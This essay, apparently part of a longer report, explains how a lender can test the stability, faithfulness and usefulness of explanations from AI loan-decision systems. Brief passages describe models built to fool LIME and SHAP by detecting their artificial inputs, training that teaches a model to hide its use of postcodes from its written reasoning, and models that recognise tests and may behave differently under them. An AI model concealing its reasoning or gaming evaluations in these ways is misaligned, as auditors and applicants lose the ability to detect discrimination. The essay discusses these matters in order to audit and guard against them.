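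### Telling an unsteady explanation from an unsteady model

If the lender explains its language model instead of the formula, the model's randomness adds to the variation. The lender can separate the two sources by holding each one steady in turn. First, it has the model decide the same set of copies several times and fits the weights each time, so any differences between the weights must come from the model. Then it draws a new set of copies for each fit, but runs the model on each copy enough times to use an approval rate instead of a single answer. Most of the remaining variation comes from the choice of copies.

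Written reasons need a different test. The language model in the previous section refuses the same file ten times, citing debt in five runs and the applicant's short time in the job in the other five. To check these reasons, the lender can make one version of the file with much less debt and another with many more years in the job, then run each version many times. If less debt always leads to approval and longer service never does, the five explanations that cited the job were wrong. If each change leads to approval in about half the runs, the model may really refuse on different grounds in different runs. If either change alone always leads to approval, as it would under the formula, both reasons are correct and only the stated reason varies.

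### Similar cases with different explanations

A small change in a file can alter the explanation but not the decision. Suppose the lender scores income and debt separately and keeps the lower result:

score = min(0.05 × income − 2.1, 0.9 − 0.04 × debt ratio)

Two applicants both have a debt ratio of 25%, but one earns 39,900 and the other 40,100. They score −0.105 and −0.1, and the lender refuses both. An explanation based on the slope of the score attributes the first refusal entirely to income and the second entirely to debt, because only the lower of the income and debt results affects the score.

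This explanation is unstable but faithful, since the slope jumps at an income of 40,000. It is still poor advice, because both applicants need an income of at least 42,000 and a debt ratio of at most 22.5% to get a loan.

Subhash and colleagues note that an explanation's stability depends partly on how sharply the model's response bends, but that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model does. The lender can find out whether the model or the method is causing the difference by drawing the model's response curves for both cases. If the curves differ in the same way as the explanations, the difference comes from the model, and if they are nearly identical, it comes from the explanation method.

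*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites a test that exposed faults in several kinds of saliency map, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. Researchers shifted all of a network's input data by a constant in a way that left its predictions identical, yet the maps gave wrong attributions.

The loan formula shows how this happens. A crude attribution method multiplies each input by its weight, which gives our applicant 2.0 for income, −1.0 for debt and 0.4 for years in the job. If the lender instead records income as the amount above 30,000 and raises the constant from −1.5 to 0 to compensate, every applicant gets the same score as before. But our applicant's figure for income falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so debt now appears to matter most. SHAP avoids this fault because it measures each input from its average.

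Some instability in explanations is unavoidable. In 2022 Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved that no attribution method can both vary smoothly between similar cases and always point people towards a change that would get them a better decision. Suppose a lender offers ordinary loans to people who earn at least 42,000 and subsidised loans to people who earn at most 38,000, and applicants can change their income by up to 2,000. Someone on 39,900 can qualify only by earning less, and someone on 40,100 only by earning more. To point both in the right direction, the attribution for income must be negative just below 40,000 and positive just above it. A smooth attribution would therefore have to be zero at 40,000, where it would give the applicant no direction even though earning either 2,000 less or 2,000 more would qualify them for a loan.

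### Steady explanations that ignore the model

A method can be perfectly steady without using the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, and shows that its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

An edge detector would do very well on the first three checks, even though its output would stay the same if someone replaced the model with a completely different one. It depends only on the picture, so it produces the same result every time, and a slightly altered picture usually has nearly the same edges. Its output would also agree with the saliency maps it resembles. A person may even find it convincing, because the edges can coincide with the features that seem relevant to the model's answer. The lender's explanations would have the same flaw if it printed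 "income, debt ratio, years in job" under every decision.

A good way to catch such methods is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. Schuster and Boge describe a study in which saliency maps for trained networks were strikingly similar to maps for untrained networks with random weights. The lender can run the same kind of test by reversing the sign on debt in the formula. LIME passes, because its weight for debt changes from −0.04 to 0.04.

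An explanation that passes this test has been shown to depend on the model, but it may still not answer the lender's question. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, described in the previous section, implies that SHAP can't be relied on to show whether raising an input would raise the score. In a model with one input, for example, SHAP assigns that input a contribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score. If those scores are −0.1 and 0.4, the contribution is −0.5 whether the response curve is rising or falling at the applicant's income. The figure could be exact, and identical every time, and the applicant still couldn't use it to decide whether to seek a higher income.

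### Models built to give harmless explanations

LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial copies of a case, which a dishonest lender can exploit. Suppose a lender wants to secretly refuse everyone from certain postcodes. Randomly generated copies often contain combinations that no real file would, such as two years in a job at an employer that opened last month, so the lender can train a second program to recognise the copies. The system then applies the postcode rule to real files and the ordinary loan formula to the copies. LIME's explanation accurately describes the loan formula, but that formula doesn't decide any real application.

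Dylan Slack and colleagues built models of this kind in 2020, using data that included German loan applications and the COMPAS records. The models discriminated on real cases, but LIME and SHAP often attributed their decisions to irrelevant features.

Repeating the explanation or comparing LIME with SHAP would not expose the trick. An auditor has a better chance of exposing it by taking a real application and changing only the postcode. That change gives the second program little to detect, and the difference in decisions would reveal the rule.

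### Does agreement between methods support trust?

Schuster and Boge, two philosophers at TU Dortmund, propose two separate requirements for explanations. Explanation method robustness concerns a single method, X. Let z be a case together with its decision, z* another such pair, and X(z) the explanation that the method gives for z. The method should satisfy

if d′(z, z*) < ε, then d(X(z), X(z*)) < δ

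where d′ measures the distance between cases, d the distance between explanations, and ε and δ are tolerances that depend on the context. This has much the same form as the rule of Dwork and colleagues for decisions. The method should also give clearly different explanations for clearly different cases or models.

Explanatory robustness concerns agreement. A second method, Y, should give nearly the same explanation as X for the same case:

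d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

Here φ translates one method's output into the other's terms, which matters because methods can appear to conflict when they don't. For our applicant's debt ratio, LIME gives −0.04 and SHAP gives +0.2, but multiplying LIME's weight by the applicant's difference from the average, 25 − 30, also gives +0.2. Schuster and Boge therefore require that the methods share a goal. They also require that two methods' explanations differ when the cases or models are clearly different, so that methods cannot pass by agreeing on everything.

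The demand that explanations differ doesn't fit every method. Under the loan formula, LIME correctly gives every applicant the same weights (0.05, −0.04 and 0.1), whether they are approved or refused. Schuster and Boge allow for exceptions, but the demand works better for comparing models than for comparing applicants.

They sensibly propose establishing that each method is robust by itself before comparing the methods, because erratic methods could agree by chance. They cite a comparison in which no method was fully stable, though methods that use the model's gradients did better than those that only query it from outside. They also cite evidence that LIME and SHAP rarely agree.

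The argument for agreement is that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins, who called truth "the intersection of independent lies". Much depends on the word "independent". Suppose two methods each identify the most important of three inputs correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, agreement is strong evidence. Now suppose instead that in 20% of cases something fools both methods into choosing the same wrong input, and that their other errors are independent:

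| | Both right | Both wrong in the same way | Disagree | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 49% | 4.5% | 46.5% | 92% |
| Shared error in 20% of cases | 61% | 21% | 18% | 75% |

With the shared error, the methods agree far more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence, raising the chance of a correct answer only from 70% to 75%. If a third method had the same weakness, agreement among all three would raise it only to 73%, because the shared error always produces agreement, while three methods are less likely than two to all be correct.

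LIME and SHAP can share an error of this kind, as the model with the hidden postcode rule shows. Testing each method separately, or checking that its explanations vary between cases, does not make the two methods' errors independent. Agreement between methods is therefore weak support for an explanation unless they work in substantially different ways. Disagreement is more informative, because if two methods address the same question and still conflict once their outputs are put in the same terms, at least one of them is wrong.

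Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly their two requirements predict correct explanations. They still call consistency "in general the only available means" of making explanations more trustworthy, since there is no known correct explanation to compare with. That is too strong for claims about the system's behaviour, which can be tested directly. If an explanation implies that an income of 42,000 would have led to approval, the lender can check by rerunning the system with that income.

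### The prediction test for written reasons

A reader can help test a language model's written reasons in a similar way. The reader sees a case and the model's decision, then is shown a changed version of the case and predicts what the model will decide about it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual two phases, in which the reader predicts first without the explanation and then with it. The first phase is necessary because a reader can often guess correctly just by assuming that the decision will stay the same.

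Mayne and colleagues measure the result as the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If loan officers correctly predict 70 of 100 AI decisions without the explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled people more often than they helped.

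Many older tests plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the explanation mentions that the model used it. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests become uninformative as models learn to ignore such hints. Their own study instead used 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets, with other models making the predictions.

Their results are the best evidence in favour of written reasons. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

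It is less clear that the benefit comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They see this drop as evidence of self-knowledge, and it appeared in all five model families. But the other model's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own, so most of the gain could come from any sensible explanation of the answer.

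The evidence from human readers is weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered general-knowledge questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

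Models that made the same kind of predictions improved much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. A model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. A lender should therefore test explanations on the loan officers who will read them.

Karvonen and colleagues give more recent grounds for caution. They found that models that reason in writing before answering showed many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning, which was sometimes unfaithful. Training models to explain their own behaviour had mixed results, but training them on the narrower question of whether a particular edit would change their response worked much better and carried over to new kinds of prompts. They also cite a training method that raised scores by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints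 but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles in which a few listed facts could decide the answer, whereas Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations, where almost any phrase could be the cause. The three figures in a loan file are like the facts in those profiles, so written reasons may be fairly informative about their effect, but are probably less informative about the effect of a phrase in the covering letter.

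*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which delete words from the input and compare the outputs, do not suit explanations that models write about themselves. This objection applies less to the prediction test when the changed cases are realistic, as they were in Mayne and colleagues' work. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. If the lender will ask the system for explanations in use, it should therefore also ask for them when testing it.

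Good predictions also do not show how the model reached its decision. A lender could predict many refusals from stated debt ratios even if the model had relied on postcodes that are associated with high debt. The gain is also an average, so it can be high even when some explanations are badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues note that their tests gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that it is unknown whether the results hold when models have such an incentive.

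### When training changes what a model writes

Training could create such an incentive by accident. Suppose the lender wants its model to stop using postcodes, and during training it penalises the model for mentioning them in the reasoning it writes before answering. The model may learn to stop mentioning postcodes while still using them, and anyone who read only the reasoning would think the problem had gone.

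The lender should penalise the effect on decisions instead, which it can measure by changing the postcode.

Other training goals can make a model's reasoning harder to check even when they don't reward concealment. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to track coin flips. A length penalty led it to use abbreviations, and readers could no longer be certain what it was reasoning about.

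### A checking procedure

The lender can start with the cheapest checks and fix any failure before moving on.

1. Write down the question that the explanation has to answer, such as what change would reverse a refusal. Measure how often the decision itself flips.
2. Try the explanation method on a model whose workings are known. Given the loan formula's scores, LIME should return weights of 0.05, −0.04 and 0.1.
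3. Reverse one of those weights and check that the explanation changes to match. This catches methods that behave like an edge detector.
4. Explain the same real decision about 20 times. If the most important inputs keep changing, find out whether the model or the choice of copies is responsible, and use more copies or more runs.
5. Explain slightly different versions of the file. Where the explanation jumps, compare the response curves to see whether the model's behaviour jumps too.
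6. Compare the result with a method that answers the same question in a different way, preferably without the same kind of artificial copies. Investigate any disagreement, and don't treat agreement as proof.
7. Use the explanation to predict decisions on real files with plausible changes, and record the predictions before running the system. Include changes that should make no difference, and run each file repeatedly. For written reasons, have some loan officers predict with the explanations and others without. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% takes about 370 predictions in each group.
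8. Break the results down by type of applicant, because, as Subhash and colleagues warn, explanations can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Repeat the checks on real decisions whenever the model changes.

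## Deciding how far to rely on the system

After these tests, the lender knows how often its language model's decisions flip, which changes to a file alter them, and how well the model's explanations predict them. The lender still has to decide whether to use the model and, if so, whether a loan officer must approve each decision.

### Is a good record enough without an explanation?

Some philosophers hold that people can be justified in relying on a system they cannot explain, as long as it is usually right. The best-known version of this view is computational reliabilism. As Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines it, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. ("Reliable" here means usually correct, not repeatable.)

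The view is most persuasive in medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts the philosopher Alex John London's argument that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. If a hospital rejected the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody could explain it, some patients would go undiagnosed. The same reasoning applies to loans. If an opaque model wrongly refuses 4 in every 100 good applicants and an explainable formula wrongly refuses 7, insisting on the formula denies loans to three more good applicants in every 100.

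Reliabilists also doubt that explanations can do what their supporters want. An explanation often comes from a second program, such as LIME, and Durán and Pozzi (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that this program may be wrong too. Checking it with a third program raises the same problem. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because a lender can instead change details in applicants' files and test whether the model's decisions fit the explanation.

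Durán argues that reliance on a system should rest on its technical performance, its fit with established knowledge, and its survival of debate and replication among experts, so a high test score is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could tell criminals from non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs, because nothing known about crime supports judging people by the curve of their mouths.

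Buijsman argues for explanations partly on the reliabilists' own terms, by judging the quality of the final decisions rather than of the model's outputs. A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" has little to go on when deciding whether to overrule it. An applicant who accepts the facts in the file but disputes the model's conclusion cannot argue against reasoning that nobody can state. Developers who do not know why a mistake happened will struggle to prevent the next one. An accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one that people can question and correct. Buijsman also cites philosophers who think people deserve a chance to understand and influence decisions about their lives even if the outcomes would be the same.

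Buijsman concedes that current methods cannot explain complex models well enough for these purposes, so strictly requiring explanations would rule them out of high-stakes decisions. The proposed compromise is to use an opaque model for supporting work, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. For example, a lender might use the model to spot payslips that contradict the stated income, then have an officer check them and apply the loan formula.

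The two sides disagree about whether a system's track record is a guide to how it will perform in new conditions. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images with and without Covid come from different collections, which also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. The model learns these differences, so it does very well in testing but less well on images from elsewhere.

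Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. On this account, knowledge requires more than a high proportion of right answers. The belief that an output is correct must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. High accuracy can be weak evidence that a belief is safe in this sense. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is right 98% of the time.

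Statistical theory supports part of this argument, because the theory's guarantees of accuracy cover only new cases from the same source as the old ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, add that a guarantee based on test data holds only if the developers never used those data to choose the model.

Durán could accept most of this. Durán treats reliability as a system's propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not just its track record. Durán also allows that a system may be reliable only locally, and suggests that this was the underlying cause of the difficulties abroad with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors.

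The remaining dispute is over how to show that a good record will carry over to new conditions. Where testing is possible, it is better evidence than an explanation. The hospital could find the fault in its X-ray model without any explanation by testing it on images from another hospital, and a lender can test its model on self-employed applicants. But a lender cannot test its model on borrowers in a recession that has not happened. If a faithful explanation shows that the model gives a lot of weight to overtime pay, which tends to fall in a recession, the lender has reason to expect trouble. A good record therefore seems to be enough when conditions are similar to those it came from, while explanations are most useful for conditions that the lender cannot reproduce.

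Reliabilism is less helpful when failures are rare but grave. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical system with a good record that tells one cancer patient they are healthy. The system is still reliable by the reliabilist definition, and Durán and Pozzi leave open whether doctors may go on relying on it. They also warn that when only a few indicators of reliability are available, those few may carry too much weight. Grote and colleagues add that the theory may presuppose what it is supposed to provide, because it assumes that a profession already knows how to use the model properly. But legal scholars, for example, still disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores.

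### Do people's judgments follow the evidence?

Good evidence about a model helps only if the model's users act on that evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A person who trusts a system, in the sense of being willing to rely on it, can still make either mistake.

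*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Theta was right on half the questions. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

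The first two columns of figures below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The other two show how often participants would be right overall if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and they reacted to it in the same way:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy, Theta 50% right | Participants' accuracy, Theta 90% right |
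|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI system, Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with its right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. Sources alone work best for a system that is right half the time, but once it is right more than about 57% of the time, participants would do better with an explanation as well. At 90%, they would do better still by always accepting Theta's answer.

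These percentages probably exaggerate how gullible people are. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. That would explain why participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true in practice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer.

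Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked on them were still usually wrong, but they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not click. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to click and those who did not.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is weaker evidence than the main results, because the contradictions arose naturally on three questions that may have differed in other ways. Participants agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers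 that had no explanation, so the contradictions seem to have done little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

People can also look for inconsistencies between runs. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten responses to the same prompt treated agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. One said that frequent disagreement would reduce their trust in the output. Disagreement is a good reason for caution, but agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a system can fail in every run, as Adobe's documentation agent often did.

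Two studies from November 2026 also offer little evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice, so explanations may have made people slightly more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

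In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but this willingness accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Those who used the AI's explanations tended to report more willingness to rely on it, and those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less. These are correlations, so it is unclear whether using the evidence made people more sceptical or whether they were already sceptical.

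In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) found that many papers assumed that explanations produce trust, although in several experiments explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. They note that losing trust can be the right response if an explanation reveals a fault, and recommend that engineers aim for systems that deserve trust rather than systems that people happen to trust.

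Older experiments that Buijsman reviews found that people can rely on an AI too little or too much. In a 2023 study, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could revise their answers after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right 86% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They ended up 53.9% accurate, compared with 55.5% for people who had no AI. In a 2022 study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

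Telling people how accurate a system is has only a modest effect on how often they agree with it. Participants in a 2019 study agreed with a model 81% of the time when told that it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told that it was 60% accurate. A lender cannot expect a test report, good or bad, to make its officers rely on the model to the right degree.

Explanations have helped in some experiments. Buijsman cites two studies in which explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check reduced over-reliance. In a third study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot, and those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations. The answer-only group kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy dropped. Kim and colleagues' results probably differ because a reader can check an argument about a puzzle but can't check a claimed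 population figure without looking it up.

If that is right, the lender should put the applicant's bank statement next to the model's claim about debt so that the officer can compare them. It should also mix files with known wrong recommendations into a training exercise and record how often officers accept wrong advice and reject right advice, because a questionnaire about trust would not measure either rate.

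### How high the level must be

Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that takes 20 steps for each application, such as reading payslips, converting currencies and looking up credit records. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the errors are independent and any error spoils the decision, the chance of a sound decision is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For the whole process to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time.

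Real errors are seldom independent. If the same 5% of files fail at every step, perhaps because the scans are illegible, 95% of decisions are still sound. But if each of the 20 steps fails on a different 5%, every file has an error and no decision is sound. The lender therefore can't infer much about the accuracy of the whole process from the accuracy of each step, and has to measure it from end to end. Agents can also recover from mistakes. If a check after each step catches and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls to 1% and the chance of a sound decision rises to 82%, assuming the remaining errors are independent.

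A loan officer who reviews the final decision is another such check. Let e be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the officer corrects, and w the share of right decisions that the officer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

A system can be good enough to advise people without being good enough to act alone. Suppose the lender can accept wrong decisions in 1% of cases. A model that acts alone can then be wrong at most 1% of the time. If an officer corrects 80% of the model's errors and never overturns a right decision, the model can be wrong up to 5% of the time.

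The benefit of human review depends on the reviewer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode about 40% of wrong advice. If a loan officer does the same with a model that is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces errors only if the officer overturns fewer than 2.1% of the model's right decisions. People in that experiment departed from right advice at least a quarter of the time, and overturning a quarter of right decisions would raise the error rate from 5% to about 27%. Experienced loan officers may do much better, but the more accurate the model, the more careful a reviewer has to be to improve on it. With a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the officer could overturn up to 10% of right decisions before review increased errors.

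The required level also depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong decision costs 10,000, a review costs 50, and the officer corrects 40% of errors without creating new ones. Review is worth paying for if the error rate e satisfies e × 0.4 × 10,000 > 50, so the model must be wrong more than 1.25% of the time. Reversible errors are less serious. A lender can reverse a wrong refusal on appeal, but it may never recover money it has lent to a fraudster. The wrong charges and refunds in the Princeton study fall between these two cases.

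It makes sense to demand more evidence as the model gets more freedom:

| What the model may do | What the lender should establish first |
|---|---|
| Point out items for an officer to check | Officers can easily see when it is wrong |
| Recommend a decision | Officers decide better with it than without it |
| Decide, subject to appeal | Errors are few and reversible, and appeals correct them |
| Take actions that nobody can undo | The whole process meets the required level, including with faulty and hostile files |

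Demanding perfection would be unreasonable when the alternative is a person, because people are inconsistent too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The book also reports that when software consultants each estimated the time needed for the same tasks on two occasions, their own estimates differed by 71% on average. The physicians in the study of patients' gender and tone also sometimes disagreed with one another.

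Language models can be more consistent than people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that they often answered too consistently to match real people, who sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. This consistency makes a simulated population less realistic, but it is an advantage when a model decides who gets a loan.

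To compare officers with the model fairly, the lender should give both the same files, some of them twice. Raw agreement can be misleading here, because it favours anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. Two officers who each approve 90% of files at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Chidichimo and colleagues use, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

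If the two officers actually agree on 91% of files, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Consistency can also do harm when everyone uses the same system. Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If three lenders use officers whose mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and it always repeats its decision, all three will refuse 10%. Each lender makes as many mistakes as before, but now the same people are refused every time and can't get a loan from any of them. The lenders also lose a useful warning, since disagreement between colleagues often shows that a case is difficult or that someone has made a mistake.

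There is some evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. Buijsman cites a study of 758 consultants in which those who used GPT-4 to develop product ideas performed 40% better individually, but the diversity of their ideas as a group was 41% lower. The study concerned creative work, so it is only weak evidence about loans. When everyone uses the same system, a single correction can fix an error for all of them, but only after someone finds it.

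### Do test results carry over to use?

Even a thorough test measures only how the model performs under the conditions of the test, and those conditions can change for reasons unrelated to the system. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, whose mutations made many of its early symptoms less useful for predicting who had it. Similarly, a rise in unemployment could make years in a job less useful for predicting whether a borrower will repay.

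The system can also change the conditions itself, an effect researchers call performativity. If the lender tells refused applicants that they would have been approved with five years in their job, some will stay in their jobs just to get a loan. Time in a job will then predict repayment less well.

The lender therefore has to keep measuring after it starts using the model. Suppose decisions normally flip in 2% of pairs of runs, and each month the lender runs 500 recent files twice. It should expect about 10 flips. If it investigates whenever there are 16 or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 20, and it will notice a doubling of the flip rate about five times in six. This check detects only unreliability, so the lender should also track the mix of applicants, the approval rate for each group, and how often officers and appeals overturn decisions. It could also approve a small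 random sample of applicants just below the boundary to learn whether they repay, accepting some losses.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its report based on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents as separate parts of oversight. The institute reported in December 2026 that some models can recognise tests. These models may behave differently when tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use and monitoring more important.

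Lenders in the European Union will soon have legal duties concerning the reliability of AI systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity consistently throughout their life cycle. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be resilient to errors, faults and attempts at manipulation, and those that keep learning in use must have safeguards against training on their own biased outputs.

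The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's credit. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. Article 15 gives no numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level, so a lender that wants its model to refuse people without review will have to choose a figure and defend it.
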